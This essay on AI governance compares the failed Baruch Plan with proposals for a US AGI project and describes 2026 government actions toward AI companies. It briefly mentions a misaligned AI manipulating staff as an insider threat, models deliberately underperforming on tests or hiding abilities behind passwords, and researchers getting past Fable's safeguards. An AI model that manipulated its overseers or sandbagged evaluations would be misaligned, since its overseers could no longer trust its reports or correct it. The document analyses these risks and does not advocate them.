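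The two sides also disagreed about who would control the Authority. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected the United States to control any such body in practice. The UN commission recognized the broader danger that an authority with a monopoly might abuse it. Its second report, in 1947, described the Authority's ownership as a trust held for the member states and proposed that the treaty itself settle how plants and stockpiles would be distributed.

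In late December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing. The talks continued until November 1949, but the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb that August.

### Why international control failed

Baruch is an obvious person to blame for the plan's failure. He made the plan harsher, spent much of his effort on the veto, and had few advisers who understood atomic energy. Acheson and other critics thought the veto hardly mattered, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which other countries could make without the Security Council. Wu faults the American side more generally for relying too much on a technical scheme and giving too little thought to what the Soviet Union required.

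But the Soviets objected to much more than Baruch's additions. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. Both proposals came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, so a different negotiator offering the original report would have met the same objections.

Evidence from the Soviet side suggests that Stalin would have refused any version. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, he launched a crash programme to build a bomb. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written for the Wilson Center by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, cites cables from late 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent international control with inspection bodies. Holloway reads this as an attempt to deny the United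 States any political gain from its monopoly, not as evidence that Stalin wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. At the time, another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

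The American commitment was also weak. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had for the talks and continued them for propaganda. Many officials thought the bomb was essential to the defence of Europe, and those who expected the monopoly to last for years saw little urgency in giving it up.

Even if the governments had been sincere, a more basic obstacle would have remained. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed the locations of Soviet atomic plants to American bomber crews. The Soviet Union had reason to fear an attack, since several American generals favoured striking before it had a bomb. Openness was risky for the United States too, because it could have revealed how few bombs the country had.

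Zaidi and Dafoe therefore describe the failure as overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They doubt that better policymaking would have changed the outcome, and can imagine success only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides. Of the explanations, Stalin's determination to build a bomb has the most direct evidence, including cables that Wu could not see when writing in 1972. But Stalin made that decision after seeing the United States use two bombs, so his refusal does not show that a country would reject shared control if nobody yet had the weapon.

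Less ambitious agreements did better. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a comparison between the Baruch Plan and the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was relatively successful. The treaty accepted the arsenals of the five countries that had already tested weapons and applied inspections to the others, so no great power had to disarm first. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than targeted enforcement.

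### A monopoly of four years

The American monopoly lasted 49 months from the first test. Bush and James Conant, another senior science adviser, had predicted that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. Groves, who believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the precision industry to use it, thought 20 years was more likely. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

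It is still uncertain how much spying shortened the gap. Herbert York, an American weapons scientist whom Wu quotes, at first thought spying was the main reason the Soviet Union moved so quickly, but became less sure after seeing what Soviet engineers achieved in other fields. He added that it is easier to do something a second time, even for someone who knows only that it is possible. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one in absolute terms.

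The United States misjudged its lead because it knew little about the Soviet programme. Many American officials were so confident in the lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. But better intelligence might not have made the world safer. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible news of Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for a preventive attack.

The monopoly also gave the United States less power than it expected, and no decisive strategic advantage. The country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, had trouble assembling and delivering them, and lacked the information to choose targets. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, came to favour international control after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. Communist governments took over much of Eastern Europe during the monopoly.

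### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The US government funded atomic energy from the start and could nationalize it in 1946 because there was almost no private industry to take over. But private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that wanted the same monopoly would have to buy, seize or restrict firms with investors and customers. An international authority would have to deal with these firms as well as with states. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that international organizations such as the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by private companies, and often strongly opposed to it.

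Commercial use makes the problem harder for AI. Atomic power was not yet in commercial use in the 1940s, so shutting down private work cost the economy little, whereas businesses around the world already use AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan also depended on separating safe activities from dangerous ones, which was difficult even for uranium. The same AI model may both write ordinary software and find weaknesses in a power grid's computers, so an authority could not distribute a harmless version as easily as the plan's consultants hoped to distribute denatured fuel.

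The sharpest difference between the bomb and AI is that an AI model can be copied. Fuchs could pass on information about the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took years even with his help. Someone who stole a model's weights could skip the production stage. Baruch thought 12 months' warning was dangerously short, and a theft of weights might give almost none. But training a comparable model from scratch requires large amounts of specialized hardware, so controlling chips could serve some of the purpose that controlling uranium served in 1946.

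AI differs from the atomic bomb in two other ways. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but the worst risks from AI are harder to demonstrate, and without such an event governments may not take a proposal as radical as Baruch's seriously. The value of more atomic weapons also levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, so the Soviet Union could recover from a four-year lag without matching every American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI. In an intelligence explosion, a follower four years behind might never catch up.

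## A US government AGI project

Proposals for an American AGI project differ mainly in how they would involve the private companies that already have the models, the researchers and most of the computers.

### Four versions of the project

The best-known version of this idea is *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It is mostly a forecast. Once AI systems can help novices make biological weapons or break into critical systems, Aschenbrenner expects Washington to act as suddenly as it did in March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to appropriating trillions of dollars within weeks. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site.

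Aschenbrenner wants to pool the best scientists, every available AI chip and, through a coalition of democracies, the resources of allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The companies might stay under their current owners. He imagines the labs, the cloud providers and the government forming a joint venture that would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The government would command the project, with a role for Congress and perhaps Senate confirmation of its senior officials. He leaves the rest of the command structure open and complains that hardly anyone has worked on it.

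The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) proposes a more limited plan. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. This would pool money and hardware but leave staff and secrets inside separate companies. The Commission's goal is systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, and neither of its two recommended steps concerns safety.

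*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how a merger might happen in a crisis. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and a leak reveals that its newest system may be misaligned. A committee of company executives and government officials then takes charge. In one of two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of OpenBrain's closest American rivals and make them sell it most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

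In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyse a "US National Project" and argue against it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. In their account, the government could nationalize the companies, set up its own laboratory, form a partnership or back a single company. It would absorb friendly projects, block hostile ones and automate AI research, possibly in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage. Government officials would lead the project instead of chief executives and company boards.

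They list seven ways for such a project to fail. It might lose its lead, let dangerous capabilities spread, provoke a war, run into technical limits, or build a misaligned system. Even a working superintelligence might not overcome a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Finally, government could fail, either because someone uses the AI to seize power or because leaders are too afraid of abuse to use it.

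### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". The Secretary of Energy carries out the mission, and the president's science adviser provides general leadership. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

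The Genesis Mission's main product is a computing platform for scientists. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes a single login that gives laboratories, universities and companies access to government datasets, supercomputers, software agents and a "Model Access Gateway" to frontier models, which makes the government a customer for those models. By its first anniversary the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project applies AI to building and running nuclear plants, and another simulates up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in a day. The department calls all this "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI of any kind.

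Genesis is not the kind of AGI project that any of the four proposals describes. It does not merge companies or stop anyone from training models. The Department of Energy lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as partners, but they remain competitors. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, contrasts the Manhattan Project's single goal with the 26 that Genesis had at the time. Genesis now has 33. Private companies also have far more computing power than the department, and IFP doubts that it should try to lead in this area.

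The Genesis Mission's budget is far smaller than those of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Barnett and Scher note that each of those projects took about half a percent of GDP in its peak years, which today would be more than $150 billion a year. The Senate's draft spending bill for the 2027 fiscal year would give Genesis about $468 million, roughly 0.3% of that. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) also reports commitments of more than $5 billion from other agencies and $2.5 billion from industry in computing, model access and similar help.

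Genesis could still make a later AGI project easier to start. The order requires the department to vet users, set security standards and draw up agreements for sharing models and data with companies, and a government planning a merger would need all of these. The national laboratories already know how to handle classified work. But a platform open to hundreds of institutions is almost the opposite of the sealed site Aschenbrenner describes.

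### Keeping the weights safe

Security is the strongest argument for involving the state. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attack each should be likely to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
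| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company needs at least SL4 to keep out a foreign intelligence service. A national AGI project would need SL5, because it would be the most valuable target in the world. Aschenbrenner expects stealing the weights to become the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

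Existing security seems to fall well short of this. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, a new project that took on the labs' staff would take on spies too. Aschenbrenner proposes extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material, less freedom for researchers to leave, and physical protection of the data centres by the government. The government would not need to own the models to do this, since intelligence agencies could impose the same rules on a private contractor. Ownership might make the rules easier to enforce, however, because managers who want to sell the product have a reason to resist keeping the weights in an isolated facility, where they are hard to offer to millions of customers.

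When the government steps in matters more than the form of ownership. Aschenbrenner argues that the government would need a couple of years for a crash programme in security, and that if it stepped in only during an intelligence explosion, the weights and secrets would already have been stolen. Barnett and Scher warn that a misaligned AI inside the project would be an insider threat that vetting cannot prevent. It could manipulate staff or act through any systems it can reach.

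### Whether it would stop

A single project could pause on one person's order, while several companies would first have to agree. Barnett and Scher agree that a halt might be simpler to arrange with fewer developers. They also think that if the project's leaders came to see its strategy as too dangerous, the project could switch to designing the technology for enforcing a halt worldwide.

Aschenbrenner also wants the project to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but his own example shows how hard that would be. Staff propose delaying the next training run by three months because the measurements of a new system look ambiguous. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. He does not say what the project should do. In *AI 2027*, the committee decides a similar question by six votes to four. In one ending it votes to slow down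 and humans keep control of the AI, and in the other it votes to continue and everyone dies. The scenario is fiction, but it is plausible that centralization would leave the decision to a small group whose vote we can't predict.

The reasons for founding a project would influence that vote. If Congress had paid for a race to AGI, as the Commission recommended, a director who stopped would have to defend the decision to the people who had demanded speed. The staff would also have joined to win the race. Barnett and Scher suggest weakening this pressure by, for example, choosing leaders who openly acknowledge the risk of catastrophe, adding civilian advisers and preparing plans for a pause in advance. They would also prefer a project to aim for a specific strategic capability rather than superintelligence, because it might then need only less capable and less dangerous systems.

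A director would also need to know how large the lead was. Barnett and Scher point out that a Chinese developer could make its models deliberately underperform on tests, or lock their abilities behind a password. American officials misjudged the Soviet atomic programme in the 1940s and would have similar trouble judging a rival's AI progress. If they underestimated the lead, they would not dare to pause, and if they overestimated it, a rival might overtake them during the pause.

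Barnett and Scher rate a national project as low risk for misuse by outsiders such as terrorists, because it keeps the technology out of their hands, but high risk for loss of control of AI, war, and the lock-in of a bad political order. They rate the present arrangement, in which companies compete under light regulation, as high risk for misuse and loss of control and medium risk for war and lock-in. These ratings are the judgments of two researchers who expect any fast route to superintelligence to end badly.

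### Whether it would be competent

Aschenbrenner prefers a government project because he trusts startups even less than the state. He thinks the labs have not shown the seriousness that their own warnings call for. But he expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb, and he is not confident that it would handle an intelligence explosion well. He notes that the committee Roosevelt set up in 1939 gave Enrico Fermi, who went on to build the first reactor, only $6,000 for his research, and that it ignored for months a British report that a bomb was feasible. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's warning to Roosevelt, thought official slowness had delayed the work by at least a year.

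Genesis is modest evidence that the government can organize quickly when it buys from industry. The Energy Department received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks for its March 2026 funding round, and it brought Lux online in under a year. It showed the platform 240 days after the order, although the audience saw a pre-recorded video, after several false starts. This doesn't show whether officials could manage frontier research.

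Staffing would be harder than for Genesis. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many researchers at the leading labs come from abroad. Some researchers would refuse to work under surveillance or for the military. A joint venture could keep paying the companies' salaries, which the civil service could not match, but it would also keep some of the commercial interests that a state project is supposed to remove. If the project lost a large share of its best staff in the merger, its lead might shrink just when it had planned to use it.

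Secrecy in a government AGI project would cut off the people most likely to notice a mistake. Outside researchers can now test the models that companies release, and employees who think their employer is reckless can resign and say so. In a classified project, outsiders might not see a model until officials had decided to use it, and an employee who publicly described a safety problem could face prosecution. The project could give independent experts security clearances and full access, but the government would choose those experts and could dismiss them.

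### Who could give orders and who could refuse

Aschenbrenner makes a positive case for presidential command. He finds it absurd that a chief executive or a nonprofit board should control the most powerful military technology in existence, and he thinks a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that the state already has the means to seize power or kill most of its citizens, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for centuries. He says the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested, apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

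One of his own footnotes weakens this argument. He writes there that a chief executive could stage a coup without employees' help because AI would by then have replaced most of them. The same applies to a president who could give an illegal order to AI agents instead of officers. The checks that employees and officers provide would survive only if the project's designers built equivalents into the AI systems and the rules for instructing them.

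Classification also strengthens the president's position, because the executive branch decides what is secret and who may see it. Three institutions could still oppose the president.

Congress has the most power over such a project because it controls the funding. For example, both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and the director of the Genesis mission told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding". Congress could also write a project's charter, require Senate confirmation of its leaders and set up a joint committee with full access, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. Without such legislation, it would have less oversight. The Genesis order, issued by the president, requires an annual report to the president but no equivalent report to Congress. Control of funding would also give Congress less power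 if the project could fund itself, and a joint venture that sold AI services might soon earn more than any committee could withhold.

Courts can stop a president who exceeds the law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, less than eight weeks after he had seized them. That was very fast for a court, but at the rate of progress in Forethought's example of an intelligence explosion, the project's methods would become nearly six times more efficient in eight weeks. Courts can rule only if someone with standing sues. The steel companies had obvious reasons to object, but companies that had agreed to merge might not. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which has ended some lawsuits.

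Inspectors general, the auditors inside federal departments, can demand documents and report what they find to Congress. Of the three, only they would have staff on site. But the president can remove them, and the secretary of defense can block some of their investigations on national security grounds if he tells Congress. President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them. An inspector would also need experts who could examine the model itself, since the accounts would not reveal whether it was secretly loyal to one person.

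### The argument over public ownership

Support for a state takeover extends beyond people who worry about China. Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing journalist who writes about the security state, called for nationalization in October 2026 and clarified the demand three days later, after readers mistook it for a bailout. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the government should take the companies and pay their owners nothing, to avoid repeating what France did in the 1980s, when it paid heavily for the industries it nationalized.

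Ackerman's reasons concern power more than safety engineering. He argues that a handful of owners control a technology that they themselves describe as potentially catastrophic and expect to destroy white-collar jobs, and that the public cannot see inside the labs to judge whether these warnings are sincere or meant to raise share prices. He also objects to companies helping to write their own rules, and reports that Anthropic has backed a draft bill that would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty and says the Defense Production Act can be the "lever of victory".

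That act is poorly suited to this purpose. It does not transfer ownership, and the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. It would also give control to the president and the defence agencies, even though part of Ackerman's complaint is that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. Creating a public owner that answers to voters would require a statute setting out who appoints the managers, who may see the models and what the military may do with them. Congress would probably face intense lobbying against it, but could attach conditions that no president acting alone would accept.

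Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as government shareholdings. He argues that competition is a process of discovery in which companies try different products and methods, and nobody knows beforehand which will work. Government owners would have to choose which firms to support, which technical approaches to pursue and which uses to allow, and politics would influence those choices. He adds that government control over an information technology threatens free speech. If AI causes harm or concentrates wealth, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

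The argument from discovery also applies to safety research, since several projects can try different alignment methods. But a bad product mostly harms its customers, who can buy another, while a misaligned AGI would harm everyone, including people who never bought anything. Competition gives companies too little reason to avoid that kind of harm. General rules could correct this in principle, though in Gan's model a safety requirement without a speed limit removed less than a third of the risk. Thierer's alternative would therefore need rules much stricter than the voluntary accord of September 2026, and probably stricter than most opponents of government control would welcome.

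## Government control of private AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the US government gained considerable influence over private AI companies without taking over any of them. It excluded Anthropic from military contracts, forced the company to withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks, and persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors. These events are the first real test of soft nationalization, the idea that the state will gradually gain control of AI companies while they remain privately owned.

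### The theory and its levers

The theory was proposed in 2024 as an alternative to Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project. It predicts that officials will use many smaller powers to steer what companies build, whom they sell to and how customers may use the products. The theory groups these powers into thirteen sets of "levers". The US government has already used many of them on other industries, and most have mild and strong versions.

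| Area | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Inspectors and permanent government liaisons inside the labs | Government approval of executives, as at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Joint work | One-off contracts | Key teams move into a national AI agency |
| Development | Companies report large training runs | Licences, or a ban on some research |
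| Customers | Companies disclose their main customers | The government is the only distributor |
| Computing power | A register of chips | The state allocates or owns the largest data centres |
| Staff and research | Security clearances | Limits on travel and changing jobs, classified research |
| Security | Companies report break-ins | Officials can switch off a deployed system |
| Ownership | A stake of 10% to 25% | A majority stake, as in General Motors in 2009 |

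The theory holds that total nationalization is unlikely, partly because the companies are so large. Google and Meta build their other products around their AI models, so the government could not easily buy their laboratories alone. Shareholders would fight a takeover, and officials would worry about ending the competition that put the United States ahead. The theory therefore predicts that the government will combine a few means of control, add more as its national security concerns grow, and buy a company only as a last resort.

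Three hypothetical scenarios illustrate this. When China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers, the government restricts where researchers may work and places liaison officers in the labs. When China develops swarms of autonomous drones, the government also puts representatives on company boards and requires permits for the newest chips. It buys a company outright only when a biotechnology start-up's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups.

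An early critic fairly objected that contracts and inspections are normal in regulated industries and do not amount to nationalization of any kind. A better sign of control is whether officials can make a company do something it has refused to do or stop it from doing something it wants to do.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was a favoured supplier before the dispute. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude model since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

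Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing laws were written without anticipating what AI could do in domestic surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's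 terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced, also on social media, that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. Its only justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, had written after the two announcements.

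Michael mainly worried that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the later appeal, mentions press reports that the company raised concerns about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

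The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that an AI supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Hegseth also objected that unelected executives should not have a veto over military operations. But the Pentagon could have addressed both concerns by switching to another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. The lawsuits were mostly about the penalties that went beyond a change of supplier.

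### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his decisions in two courts on 9 March. The older law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage a sensitive system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions in late March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

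The government's conduct undermined its case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security three days before he called it a danger, and Michael emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's broader arguments, that the president had exceeded his powers under the Constitution and the procurement laws. She also left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

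Challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion, because it did not want to manage military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use, and the majority held that the person's motive did not matter.

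Anthropic had told the court it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the reasoning could apply to any that refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deliberate subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label, as Bot Mutiny reports. The CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, calls the decision troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

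Since April, split court rulings have kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but allowed it to work for other agencies, as the government technology news site MeriTalk reported at the time. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

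The dispute did nothing to make models safer, since the government was trying to remove two restrictions that Anthropic considered necessary for safety. Anthropic was able to refuse, but this did not keep AI out of the disputed uses, because OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". The refusal did make the disagreement public, and the lawsuit revealed internal emails. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers all filed briefs supporting Anthropic. If the Pentagon had owned the only AI project, the same argument would probably have taken place in a classified meeting.

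### What the Defense Production Act and the takings clause allow

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but relied on procurement law instead. The act's main power is narrower than his threat implied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the act requires companies to fill government orders before any others and is not designed for more intrusive control.

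An order for Claude without restrictions would test the limits of this power. The Pentagon could argue that the existing model without the two contractual bans was a product Anthropic already sold, but a Claude retrained to behave differently would be a product that did not yet exist. The Commerce Department's rules under the act allow a supplier to reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that national defence matters more than a company's standard contract, and it is unclear which side would have won.

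Taking ownership is harder, because the Constitution's takings clause requires just compensation, which usually means market value. In a 1984 case about pesticide data Monsanto had given regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause. Model weights are probably trade secrets, so ordering a company to hand them over could be very expensive for the government. But the court also held that Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted when the law already allowed the government to use or disclose it. Officials might therefore avoid paying for access to a model by making it a condition of a licence or contract, which the company could in theory decline.

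The measures that officials used in 2026 cost the government very little. It owes a company nothing when it stops buying from that company, and courts have rarely required payment for export restrictions. This is a strong reason to expect the government to take over a company only as a last resort, whatever officials believe about free markets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* adds that the US government has had little experience running large state projects in recent decades, and would want companies as willing partners.

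### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The following week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of its more capable Mythos 5. Only selected users could use Mythos 5 because of its skill at finding security flaws.

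At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. No court or congressional committee took part in the decision. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening.

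The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws. It said these flaws were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make unbreakable safeguards, so the same standard would stop nearly every new model.

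Officials did this by using export law in a new way. Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented and notes that the government did not publish it or explain why it had singled out one company.

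Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the controls: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

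Anthropic obeyed the letter and negotiated rather than challenge it in court. One of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, including American organizations that defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day.

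In exchange, Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter described by the German broadcaster DW. A few days earlier, Lutnick had written about joint work on protocols and standards for assessing the security of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that he publicly said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He did not explain what this meant. The phrase is worrying for anyone concerned about control, because a model aligned with US interests as current officials define them may not be aligned with the interests of its users.

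The episode probably made Fable a little safer. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added safeguards before the government lifted the controls. But if Anthropic was right that rival models could find the same flaws, a hacker could have switched to one of them. Security teams lost a useful tool for at least two weeks, and Anthropic's foreign staff, who may have included safety researchers, lost access too.

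The larger gain for safety is that the government showed it could halt a frontier model within hours, which could be invaluable in a real emergency. But the letter restricted who could use the models and did not restrict training. In an intelligence explosion, the dangerous work would take place inside the lab, and the letter would not have stopped Anthropic's American employees from doing it.

The order also influenced companies it was not addressed to. On 26 June another developer launched its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. It called this a short-term step while the administration worked out a process for future releases. Under the 2 June order, developers could still legally decline to have their models vetted.

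### Shares in the companies

In June and July 2026 there was also talk of the government taking shares in AI companies, including a 5% stake reportedly suggested by OpenAI. The Trump administration had already taken stakes in other industries in 2025. It acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel, obtained a "golden share" in the steelmaker that lets it veto certain decisions.

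A 5% stake would give the government little control, because the other shareholders could outvote it. Contracts and export licences already give it more influence. The stake might affect the government's motives more than the company's decisions. If the Treasury earned money whenever one developer grew, officials would have a reason to favour that developer over its rivals and to resist safety rules that reduced its sales.

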